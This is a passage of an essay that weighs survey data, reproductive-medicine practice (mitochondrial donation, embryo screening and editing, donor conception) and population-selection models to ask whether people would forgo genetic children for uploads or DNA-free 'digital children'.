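In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would upload if their body was dying. In 2020, just over a quarter of 82 respondents said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. In a second group of 128, who answered in 2023 and early 2024, 38% were willing. Thornton and colleagues see this as part of growing support for uploading, but a difference of about eleven points between groups this small could be chance. The second group had also spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, with clips from a television comedy and a video game. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the stories is unknown.

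Most of the second group would have been troubled by no longer being strictly human, yet most also thought life as an upload would be worth living. Just over half wanted a physical body, and living as an avatar in a virtual world appealed to them least. When they chose the most attractive benefits of uploading from a list of thirteen, being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin. The list didn't include having digital children, and the matching list of worries didn't include losing the chance to have genetic children, so a participant could say yes to uploading without thinking about reproduction.

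Many people are reluctant to take steps much smaller than uploading. In a YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories, 20% of respondents, including 25% of men and 15% of women, said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain (Simeon, 2024, *Computer chip technology*). Couples usually decide about children together. If the same shares of men and women would consider a digital child, and partners' views were unrelated, both partners would consider one in fewer than 4% of couples made up of a man and a woman (0.25 × 0.15). Partners tend to think alike, so the real figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 15%, the share of women who would consider one.

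### Much longer lives

In a spring 2013 telephone survey for *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Of the respondents, 56% said they would not have the treatments, but 68% thought most other people would. Patel, by contrast, accepted the DNA-replacement offer for his own children but expected most parents to refuse it. The survey respondents were evidently wrong about one another, which is a reason not to put much weight on anyone's impression of what "most people" would choose.

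The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and only 9% wanted to live past 100. By design, the questions didn't specify how healthy a person of 120 would be, so respondents who pictured thirty extra years in a nursing home were in effect answering a different question from those who pictured thirty extra years of active life.

Other groups were keener. Among the philosophers, 45% would choose immortality and 41% would not. In Thornton's second group, 41% preferred to extend their lives by a fixed period of their choosing, more than a third preferred to live forever, and about a quarter wanted neither. One person who wanted neither wrote, "There is a charm in becoming compost." Mou and Lan (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, asked 462 young adults in China how they felt about several kinds of death and immortality. Living forever in a body drew the most negative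 responses, while responses to digital immortality were more mixed. People who dislike the idea of endless physical life may therefore not necessarily dislike the idea of living as an upload.

None of these people had to weigh extra years against children. Someone might want to live to 120 partly to meet their great-grandchildren.

### Digital children

Pollsters seem to have left digital children alone so far. The nearest evidence is about whether a digital mind could feel anything, since few parents would want a child who they believed had no experiences. In the philosophers' survey, 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. The American public is less sure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that in a representative sample from late 2024, 35%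 believed that sentient AIs were possible, 25% believed they weren't, and 40% didn't know. (The institute's surveys define sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.)

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 70% of American respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AIs. The survey's definition of AIs included virtual copies of human brains, so taken literally, the ban would cover any upload or digital child with feelings. But respondents were probably thinking of robots and chatbots, and might be more sympathetic to a couple who wanted a digital baby. About half also agreed that people must respect the personhood of language models that develop the capacity to suffer.

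A good way to ask about digital children would be to have people who want a family imagine one who is certain to be healthy and to love them, then ask whether they would still want a genetic child, either instead or as well. "As well" would be an important answer, because parents who had one child of each kind would still pass on their DNA.

### What enthusiasts say and what they do

People who are eager to upload are easy to find in forums and at symposia for those who share their interest, but they don't represent people in general. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo, who has spent much of his adult life among self-described transhumanists, says their values and approach to daily life are very different from other people's.

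People who welcome uploading may also have less to lose by giving up genetic reproduction. In the forum discussion about uploading, the commenter who looked forward to a more durable body had never cared about having children and said the instinct made no sense to them. So their enthusiasm is little evidence of what someone who longs for a baby would do.

Self-selection can distort a survey even when the sample looks balanced. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,099 American adults from panels matched to the census and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, using its "representative sample" option. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users were more educated, more liberal, less religious and less worried about the risks of AI, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with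 29% of the others. Age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the differences in attitude, so reweighting the answers probably wouldn't correct for those differences. Thornton and colleagues, who found 38% willing to upload, recruited their 128 participants mainly through Prolific, so the share among the general public might well be lower.

Cryonics allows a rough comparison of what people say with what they do, since anyone with enough money can arrange it today. Only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up, fewer than one in a million. Even if the 38% figure were a thousand times too high, it would imply that about two million adults worldwide would upload when dying.

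But cryonics is much less attractive than a working upload. Members must pay for it and explain it to their families, although neuroscientists are unsure whether anyone could emulate a preserved brain even in principle. The low numbers show that most people won't go to much trouble for a small chance of more life, but we can't infer from them how many would refuse a procedure that had already worked for their neighbours. Signing up also doesn't require anyone to give up having genetic children.

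It would be more useful to know whether self-described transhumanists have fewer children than similar people, but that remains an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to compare transhumanists with other people of the same age, sex, education, religion and country. For example, a forum whose readers are mostly in their twenties will include few parents, whatever those readers believe. The comparison would work best with people in their late forties, when most people have finished having children. Even if transhumanists clearly had fewer children, transhumanism might be the cause, or people who don't want children might have more time for transhumanism. In either case, the result would show a willingness to go without children, but not whether transhumanists would prefer children without DNA.

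### Hypothetical answers and changing opinions

Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to anything. Economists have often found that people say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when real money is involved. Similarly, someone who tells a researcher that they'd have a digital child doesn't have to persuade a partner, tell their own parents, or make a decision that the child can't reverse. If a survey ever finds that most people would accept the DNA-replacement offer, far fewer might actually do so, at least at first.

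Early polls can also err in the other direction. *Surveying Views on Enhancement Technologies, such as Longevity Therapies* (Fight Aging!, 2016), written by an advocate of life extension, argues that what people say when a technology is new differs greatly from what they do once it is available. Advocates have a reason to hope so, but the Pew survey offers slight support for the idea. Among respondents who had heard at least a little about radical life extension, 46% thought it would be good for society and 47% bad, compared with 38% and 56% among those who had heard nothing. Familiarity may have made people more favourable, or people who liked the idea may have been more likely to read about it.

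Pew Research Center polls people about such remote possibilities partly so that later researchers can measure how opinion has changed. It began asking about same-sex marriage in 1996, seven years before Massachusetts became the first state to allow it, and Americans' views have shifted a lot since then.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a closer precedent. Before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, many people thought "test-tube babies" unnatural, and some scientists feared that the children would have serious defects. Within weeks of her birth, most respondents in American polls favoured IVF. It is now an ordinary treatment, and millions of people have been born through it. A poll taken in 1970 would have been a poor predictor of what infertile couples did thirty years later.

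Supporters of Yudkowsky's prediction can fairly cite the history of IVF against anyone who relies on the 59% who oppose uploading. IVF's success shows that people can get used to a strange way of conceiving a child, especially once they have seen a healthy baby. But most infertile couples who used IVF had children who carried their own genes, so it doesn't show that people would get used to having no genetic connection to their children.

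IVF also became ordinary only because some doctors and patients went ahead while it still seemed strange, and governments let them. Human cloning hasn't had that chance because many countries forbid it. If the 70% who would ban sentient AI got their way, people would never see healthy digital children and change their minds.

### How much each kind of evidence should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Let *H* be the claim that most people would stop having genetic children if good alternatives were available, and let *E* be a survey result. The rule can be written as

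odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A result is strong evidence for *H* only if it is much more likely when *H* is true than when *H* is false.

Suppose someone initially gives *H* a probability of 25%, or odds of one to three. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if *H* is true | Probability if *H* is false | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
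|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-selected group is enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 26% |
| A majority of a representative sample would give up genetic children | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 54% |
| A majority of a representative sample would not | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 11% |
| A majority of a representative sample opposes uploading | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 20% |

Enthusiasm at a transhumanist gathering barely changes the forecast, because the guests would probably be enthusiastic whether or not the rest of humanity would follow them. Ten such gatherings would multiply the odds by about 1.7 if each were independent evidence, which is half the effect of the single representative survey. The actual effect would be smaller, because the same kind of person goes to all of them.

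The figures for the representative survey allow for errors in both directions. People might tell a pollster that they'd refuse and later change their minds, as many did about IVF, which is why the 0.70 isn't higher. They might also accept a hypothetical child in a survey but refuse a real one, so the 0.20 allows for that.

The last row resembles the evidence that exists. Opposition to uploading counts somewhat against *H*, but a person can dislike the idea of uploading and still want a healthier child whose cells use something other than DNA. Someone who thought that people who oppose uploading nearly always oppose having such children would use a ratio closer to 0.375, while someone who thought the two attitudes were unrelated would use 1, and the 59% would not change their confidence in *H*.

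## What parents choose when a child's health and its genes are at stake

Some parents already have to weigh a child's health against its genetic tie to them. Their choices are better evidence than survey answers about uploading because they involve real children, costs and risks. Yudkowsky's argument predicts that parents will give up their genes if the child benefits enough. At present, they can give up only a tiny part of the genome or one partner's entire contribution.

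### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Harmful variants in it can cause severe and often fatal disease. In a technique called pronuclear transfer, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg, take out both parents' nuclear DNA, and put it into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria but no nucleus.

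The UK legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, and Scientific American reports that only one clinic, in Newcastle, has a licence for it. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 22 women who had begun or completed the treatment, seven had given birth to eight children, all healthy at birth and developing normally since. One child developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself.

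The clinic offers pronuclear transfer only to women who are unlikely to benefit from embryo testing, according to LabOnline's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*. Of the 39 women in the programme who had their embryos tested instead, 41% became pregnant, compared with 36% of those who tried pronuclear transfer.

Pronuclear transfer always uses another woman's egg. The clinic could instead fertilise that egg with the father's sperm and leave out the mother's DNA, as clinics routinely do for infertile couples. This would avoid the mother's mitochondrial disease just as well, without relying on a new procedure, but the child would not be genetically hers. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme describes pronuclear transfer as a chance to have "genetically related children" without passing on the disease. In a statement published by the Progress Educational Trust, one mother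 said that "all we ever wanted was to give our child a healthy start". An ordinary donor egg could also have done that, so she probably wanted the child to be genetically hers as well.

The women who went ahead may not be typical of those who carry such variants. IFLScience reports that many women eligible for pronuclear transfer or embryo testing decided after counselling not to go ahead for the time being. Some may have turned to donor eggs, while others may have given up on having children or waited.

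### Screening embryos for many-gene traits

Patients already screen their embryos for extra chromosomes or single-gene disorders in 44% of IVF cycles, according to Mother Jones (2026). Companies such as Nucleus also sell polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate, for example, an embryo's risk of heart disease or its likely height or IQ. Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars on top of IVF and has analysed thousands of embryos. The benefits may be small, since a 2019 calculation put the average gain from choosing among five embryos at 2.5 IQ points.

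In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 Americans for *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*. They asked each person about polygenic screening, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions test. Participants had to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Those asked about screening or editing also had to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already having IVF.

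| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of using it | More likely than not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Polygenic screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |

This is a lot of interest given that the child would gain only two percentage points, and a service that prevented a serious disease would presumably attract more. But far fewer people would undergo and pay for IVF to use these services.

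The survey also bears on two of Yudkowsky's claims. He asked Patel to imagine that all of a couple's friends were accepting the DNA-replacement offer. Meyer and colleagues told some participants that nine in ten people in their position used the service, and others that one in ten did. The higher figure raised the average likelihood of use by only four percentage points for editing and five for screening. A sentence in a questionnaire is a much weaker influence than what one's friends do. But the higher figure also raised the likelihood of taking the SAT course by four points, and nobody finds that course strange, so the effect probably didn't come from making a strange technology seem normal.

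Yudkowsky also expected smarter people to be more willing to accept his offer. Participants with a bachelor's degree put their likelihood of using gene editing at an average of 38%, against 32% for everyone else. But the gap was wider for the SAT course (78% against 67%), so graduates may simply care more about getting their children into a good college.

More people approve of embryo screening when its purpose is medical. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of American adults. According to a review, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, 72% of them approved of polygenic screening, and 82% would be interested if they were already having IVF. Between 72% and 77% approved of selecting embryos for health conditions, but only 30–36% approved of it for other traits. Approval was lower in a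 second sample when the researchers raised possible concerns at the start of the survey instead of the end.

Opinion of polygenic screening is not favourable everywhere. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, about 55% of respondents opposed it and 20.5% supported it.

People's views on screening may also differ from how they would use the results. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues surveyed 1,467 Americans and 623 Chinese people for *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (2026). The Americans were more willing to test embryos for conditions such as heart disease than for traits such as low intelligence. But when choosing an embryo to implant, they relied on both kinds of information about equally. The Chinese participants showed similar patterns. These embryos were imaginary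 too, so real parents might choose differently.

Each of a couple's embryos has half of each parent's DNA, so screening affects which half the child gets, but not how much. A mother who insists on passing on her DNA therefore has as much reason to screen her embryos as one who doesn't.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo could give a child variants that neither parent has, and the child could pass them on. The only children known to have been born from edited embryos are three in China. The scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. He announced the first two births in 2018 and later received a three-year prison sentence.

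The technique has improved since then. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies Without Disease* (Brown, 2026) describes a June preprint from Columbia University scientists who used base editing on human embryos. They targeted a gene that regulates cholesterol and others that control fetal haemoglobin, and reported none of the chromosome damage or large deletions that earlier methods caused. But an edit may work in only some of an embryo's cells. *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (Undark, 2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it implants the embryo, so it could easily miss a mistake.

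The companies trying to develop embryo editing are small, and several have not lasted. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. By September it was testing its gene-repair technology on cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026). Bootstrap Bio, which hoped to raise children's intelligence, ran out of money. Preventive launched in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and says it wants to prevent disease.

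None of them can legally offer edited babies in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to each year's spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. As of April 2026, the rider still effectively made it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal restrictions on both editing and mitochondrial donation, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. About 70 countries forbid heritable editing, including the UK and Australia. China also forbids it, but in 2025 it issued rules that may allow some work on human reproductive cells under official supervision.

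Very few couples need gene editing to avoid passing on a disease. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child must inherit two to be ill, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. The chance that all five embryos in a batch have it is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so screening will almost always find one without it. Screening can't help if both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will inherit two. According to estimates from a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, fewer than a dozen American babies a year are born to couples whom screening couldn't help. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is much more common.

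A donor egg or sperm would usually protect these couples' children too, so anyone waiting for embryo editing wants a child who is both healthy and genetically related to both parents. For this reason, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, has compared embryo editing to a fertility treatment.

Poll results on gene editing vary widely with the question asked. Funk and Hefferon (2018), in *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used*, found that 72% of Americans accepted editing to treat a serious disease present at birth, while most thought that editing for intelligence would take technology too far. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured editing for serious disease, yet in 16 of them most people also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

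Renner, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 2,517 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (2026). They asked about heritable editing in general, describing it as a way both to treat disease and to enhance human traits. Of the respondents, 47.7% agreed that humanity should not have the power to do it, and 31.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to do it, given the potential benefits. Almost half thought gene editing would make it too difficult to say what is human and what isn't. They would probably be even less comfortable with a child who had no DNA.

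### How much of the genome parents would give up

Mitochondrial DNA has about 16,600 base pairs (letters), compared with about three billion in the nucleus. The egg donor therefore contributes about one letter in 180,000, and most of her letters are the same as the mother's. The mother does end one line of descent, because she inherited her mitochondrial DNA from her mother, her mother's mother and so on. But a woman who has only sons also ends that line, usually without thinking about it.

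Meyer and colleagues note that editors might one day make thousands of changes to an embryo. The effect on relatedness depends on the places where people's DNA varies. Two unrelated people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, or three million in all, so 10,000 edits would equal about 0.3% of that number. Measuring the edits against the whole genome, where they would be one letter in 300,000, understates the effect. A family that made 10,000 new edits in every generation would need 300 generations, or more than 7,000 years, to change three million letters.

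| Choice | Share of the child's DNA that comes from neither parent | Parents with a genetic tie to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic screening | None | Both |
| Embryo with 10,000 edits | About 0.0003% | Both |
| Mitochondrial donation | About 0.0006% | Both |
| Donor egg or sperm | Half | One |
| Donated embryo | All | Neither |
| DNA-replacement offer | The child has no DNA | Neither |

If every couple accepted the first three, it would show that parents value a child's health more than a few of their own genetic variants. It would be little evidence that they would accept a total rewrite, because we would expect the same result from parents who cared deeply about passing on the rest of their DNA.

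### Donor eggs and sperm

Donor conception is a closer test because one parent gives up any genetic tie to the child. But most people who use donors don't have working eggs or sperm, or don't have a partner who could supply the one they need. They are not turning down a genetic child, whereas Yudkowsky's offer is for couples who could have one. The most relevant cases are couples who could conceive together and use a donor only to spare the child a disease.

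Such couples can also accept the risk, adopt, or screen their embryos. Because of screening, far fewer couples have to choose between a healthy child and one related to them both. The women treated at Newcastle chose embryo testing or pronuclear transfer when they could have used a donor egg, which suggests that many at-risk couples prefer a genetic child if they can have a healthy one. But the Newcastle figures leave out women who went straight to a donor, so they don't measure how common that preference is.

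Using a donor doesn't guarantee a healthy child either. The Francis Crick Institute's podcast episode *Rethinking sex, artificial wombs and how to up your sperm count* discusses a Danish sperm donor who fathered nearly 200 children, and possibly more, and carried a mutation that greatly increases the risk of cancer. Several of the children have died. A couple who used his sperm to avoid passing on a disease could have had a child with a high risk of cancer.

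Fertile couples could also use donors to have cleverer children. On average, the genetic contribution to a child's IQ is midway between those of its two genetic parents. If a donor's genetic contribution were ten points higher than the father's, the child would gain five points on average, which is twice the estimated benefit of choosing among five embryos. Donor sperm also costs much less than IVF. Yet hardly any fertile couples use donors for this purpose, and many men would be insulted by the suggestion.

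Yudkowsky could reply that these men aren't attached to their DNA. They may not want to raise another man's child, or they may want one who takes after them. His offer involves no other man, and the child would still be similar to its parents. This reply is reasonable, so refusing a donor is only weak evidence that someone would refuse the DNA-replacement offer. Accepting a donor for the sake of the child's health would be much stronger evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since a father who will raise a child with a stranger's genes would probably also raise one with no genes at all, especially if the child resembled him.

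## Whether natural selection would restore genetic reproduction

Suppose most couples accepted an offer like Yudkowsky's. Every child with DNA would then come from the minority who refused, and would inherit its parents' genes and usually their opinions. If either made the child more likely to refuse, refusal would become more common among people with DNA in each generation. Cannell's appeal to human diversity suggests that a few people would still refuse, and the argument from selection implies that they could become numerous.

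### What has to pass from parent to child

For natural selection to restore genetic reproduction, people must differ in how willing they are to have genetic children, those differences must affect how many they have, and children must take after their parents. Until recently, wanting children made little difference to how many people had, because without reliable contraception anyone who had sex was likely to have them. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing* describes a study of 10,931 pairs of English mothers and daughters from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth centuries. The correlation between their family sizes was 0.02, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, it was still below 0.1.

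*Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) argues that before contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, so there was little selection for a desire to have them. Now that contraception is available, it argues, selection for that desire should be strong. Twin studies give the idea some support. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that the heritability of family size (the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences) was close to zero among Danish women before families became small. It reached 0.4 to 0.5 while families were shrinking, and most estimates for modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4.

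In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology and society stayed as they are. People might evolve to want descendants for their own sake, or to have an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change might increase reproduction sooner, through the spread of beliefs that favour large families.

An alternative to DNA would change which traits selection favours. Contraception puts the genes of people who don't much want children at a disadvantage, but the DNA-replacement offer would do the same to people who want children very much, if they accept it. A woman who adores children and accepts the offer for all six of hers would pass on none of her genes, while a lukewarm father of one who refuses because he distrusts the procedure would pass on half of his. Selection would therefore favour attachment to DNA, suspicion of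 the technology, or adherence to a religion that forbids it. The twin studies measured how many children people have, so they don't show whether any of these attitudes is heritable.

### Two forecasts of the birth rate

The United Nations' projections assume that birth rates settle around a long-term average once a country has shifted to small families. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, which describes how a heritable trait changes under selection:

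rise in fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

Here *h*² is heritability, *f* is the average number of children per woman, and *θ* is the average number of children in a child's family. If five women have one child each and five have three, the average woman has two children. But 15 of the 20 children belong to families of three, so *θ* is 2.5. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, *θ* is always one more than *f*. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman in every 30-year generation.

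This raises the median forecast for world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the forecast population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Europe's forecast fertility rises from 1.83 to 2.46.

Collins and Page acknowledge that the result depends on there being no major new influence on family life, such as robots, AI, new reproductive medicine, or virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people interact. Because the forecast leaves these out, we can't use it to predict what would happen if people could also upload their minds. Birth rates have also so far fallen instead of rising. American fertility is 1.5 children per woman, according to an interview published by Penn State, already well below the 1.85 that the unmodified UN model gives for North America in 2100.

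Arenberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that a population won't necessarily grow just because people tend to have families similar in size to their parents'. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears summarize the argument in a passage quoted in *Perpetually Declining Population?* Fertility in high-fertility groups has fallen from six children per woman to about 2.5, and may soon fall to 1.8. Many children of large families also grow up to have small ones.

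One of their numerical examples shows how this works. Women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, 80% of whom are of the same type. Women of a low-fertility type have 0.33 daughters on average, 25% of whom are of the high-fertility type. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation, even though daughters mostly take after their mothers and high-fertility women have more than one daughter on average, because too many of those daughters have small families.

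Robin Hanson compares the two papers in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* and doubts that selection will raise the birth rate soon. He finds it suspicious that selection didn't reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fall in fertility over the last few centuries, but should become strong enough to do so just now. One of the 2019 paper's authors replied in the comments that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture could keep outweighing an effect that accumulates over generations. The ancient declines are weak evidence, because if family size was as weakly inherited in Rome as it later was in England, selection would have had little effect on it.

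*Perpetually Declining Population?* instead argues that inborn desire for children varies widely within any large group. The share of people with a strong desire could be growing in every group, even while other causes lower each group's average fertility. This is possible, but falling averages can't confirm it. The post suggests looking for evidence in twins or in families that stay large for generations.

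Wanting children also differs from being able to conceive them. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* compares a hypothetical couple who could have 15 children but choose careers instead with an infertile couple who have three through medical treatment. Genetic variants that impair conception could therefore accumulate, and *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that this has already started. But the infertile couple also pass on any variants that made them want children. Future holdouts might want children more than people do now and need more medical help to have them.

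### How many children would have to stay

A simple model shows when a group of holdouts would grow:

growth per generation = (children per couple ÷ 2) × retention

Retention is the share of children who stay in the group and keep its family size. With six children per couple and 85% retention, the group grows by a factor of 3 × 0.85, or 2.55, each generation. If 1% of today's eight billion people were holdouts, their number would grow from 80 million to about 8.6 billion in five generations (2.55⁵ is about 108), or 125 years at 25 years a generation. Even 80,000 holdouts would reach eight billion in a little over twelve generations, or about three centuries.

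The group shrinks if retention falls below two divided by the number of children, which for six children is one third.

| Children per couple | 85% stay | 50% stay | One third stay | 10% stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.55 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, come close to the figures in the first cell. In the Penn State interview, the demographer Cory Anderson reports 6.1 children per woman and says that about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff's *Amish fertility in the United States* also reports just over six, both in a national survey and in Amish records. Converts account for hardly any of the growth. Anderson and Thiehoff could find only 154 in nearly a century, according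 to Amish America's *Study*.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish, 32% more than in 2017. At that rate the population doubles in about 22 years, but the model with 25-year generations predicts 18 or 19. Longer generations probably explain most of the gap, because a woman with six children is likely to still be having them in her thirties. With 30-year generations the model fits well, and a hundredfold increase takes about 150 years.

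A bad economy affects the Amish too, though, because they run farms and businesses that have to make money. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) includes an argument that their fertility has changed much like that of other Americans, although their norms and use of contraception stayed roughly constant.

Israel's Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews have similar retention. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that 13.3% of those raised Haredi have left. The rate is 5.4% among Hasidic Jews and 26.4% among Sephardi Haredim. Allowing for people who leave and join lowers the projected Haredi population in 2067 from 6.78 million to 5.86 million. Even with Sephardi retention, a group could hold its numbers with 2.7 children per couple.

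These rates measure how many people remain Haredi, not how many go on to have large families. Someone can remain Haredi and have only two children, which would make the true retention of high fertility lower, or leave and have seven. Most leavers still call themselves religious, so their families may well be larger than average.

Some groups have grown even though many members left. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, whose women had nine children on average. With families that large, a group can maintain its size by keeping only 22% of its children. But *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* says the Hutterites were remarkable for how strictly they refused birth control "at least until the second half of the twentieth century", which suggests that such strictness may not last.

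### Retention when leaving is more attractive

A young person who leaves the Amish gains things like a car and a telephone, but a child of holdouts might gain centuries of healthy life, or the certainty that their own children would never get cancer. If nine in ten accepted such benefits in each generation, as in the earlier calculation, couples would need more than 20 children each to keep the group from shrinking.

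Parents could try to hide the alternatives from their children. In an online discussion of human evolution, one participant thought communities could become immune to outside influence only by being so rigid that outsiders would call it abuse, especially of children.

Adults who leave a religious community can take their families with them. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* describes Yehuda Moses, who left a Hasidic community with his five children. Having a large family therefore doesn't guarantee that the next generation will stay in the group.

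Still, holdouts wouldn't necessarily die out if their average retention were low. Suppose there are 80 million holdouts, and every couple has six children. In one family in ten, 90% of the children stay, while in the rest only 10% do, and these rates persist from generation to generation. Average retention is initially 18%, well below the one third needed to maintain the population, so the group falls to 43 million in the next generation. But the loyal families grow by a factor of 2.7 each generation, which brings the total to 65 million in the second generation and 159 million in the third. Selection raises the group's average retention by reducing the share of families whose children tend to leave.

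There are signs of this in existing groups. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that at least 28% of Haredi leavers aged 19 to 25 are children of parents who had joined from outside, and it expects retention to be higher among long-established families. Anderson and Thiehoff likewise think the children of Amish converts are especially likely to leave.

But social change can outpace selection. Tercatin reports that around 13% of people raised Haredi who were born in the late 1950s no longer identify as Haredi. The rate fell to about 7.5% for those born from the 1960s through 1981, as the community became more closed in the 1970s, then rose to 12.5% for those born between 1997 and 2001. These swings are too fast to be genetic, so whether holdouts' children stayed would probably depend more on how the holdouts lived than on their genes, at least for the first few generations.

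### If people stopped ageing

Radical life extension would slow the takeover by keeping alive the people who had no children. Suppose nobody aged or died and each couple had only one child. Each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total population would approach 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice its starting size. With *f* children per couple, where *f* is less than two, the multiple is 1/(1 − *f*/2), so the current American rate of 1.5 would lead to four times the starting population. In reality people would still die in accidents, so a population with fewer than two children per couple would eventually shrink, but this could take thousands of years.

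Holdouts could therefore no longer become the majority just by waiting for everyone else to die, and would have to outgrow them instead. At a growth factor of 2.55, holdouts who started as 1% of eight billion people would become the majority within five generations, even if everyone else lived forever without having children. With small families or low retention, it would take much longer, if it happened at all.

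### Digital minds that copy themselves

Uploads and other digital minds might also reproduce, and biology would not limit how fast they did so. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes well over a decade to grow up, whereas an upload's copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

Even with much slower growth, uploads would outnumber the holdouts. This table starts with 80 million holdouts, who double every 20 years like the Amish, and a single upload whose copies double only once a year. It leaves out everyone else.

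| Years | Holdouts | Uploads | Holdouts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 million | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 160 million | 1 million | 99% |
| 30 | 226 million | 1.1 billion | 17% |
| 40 | 320 million | 1.1 trillion | 0.03% |

In forty years the holdouts quadruple but become a tiny minority. Whether uploads could multiply this fast would depend on how quickly anyone could build computers and power them. Holdouts would run into physical limits too, since 80 million people growing 2.55-fold each generation would number about 930 billion after ten generations. But digital minds would have centuries to multiply before the holdouts reached that point.

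Selection would also act on the uploads. Most of them might have no wish to copy themselves, just as most men have no wish to donate sperm, but those who did would soon make up nearly the whole upload population. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload and make many copies. Selection could then restore a strong drive to reproduce without restoring genetic reproduction. (Whether copies count as descent depends on the definition.)

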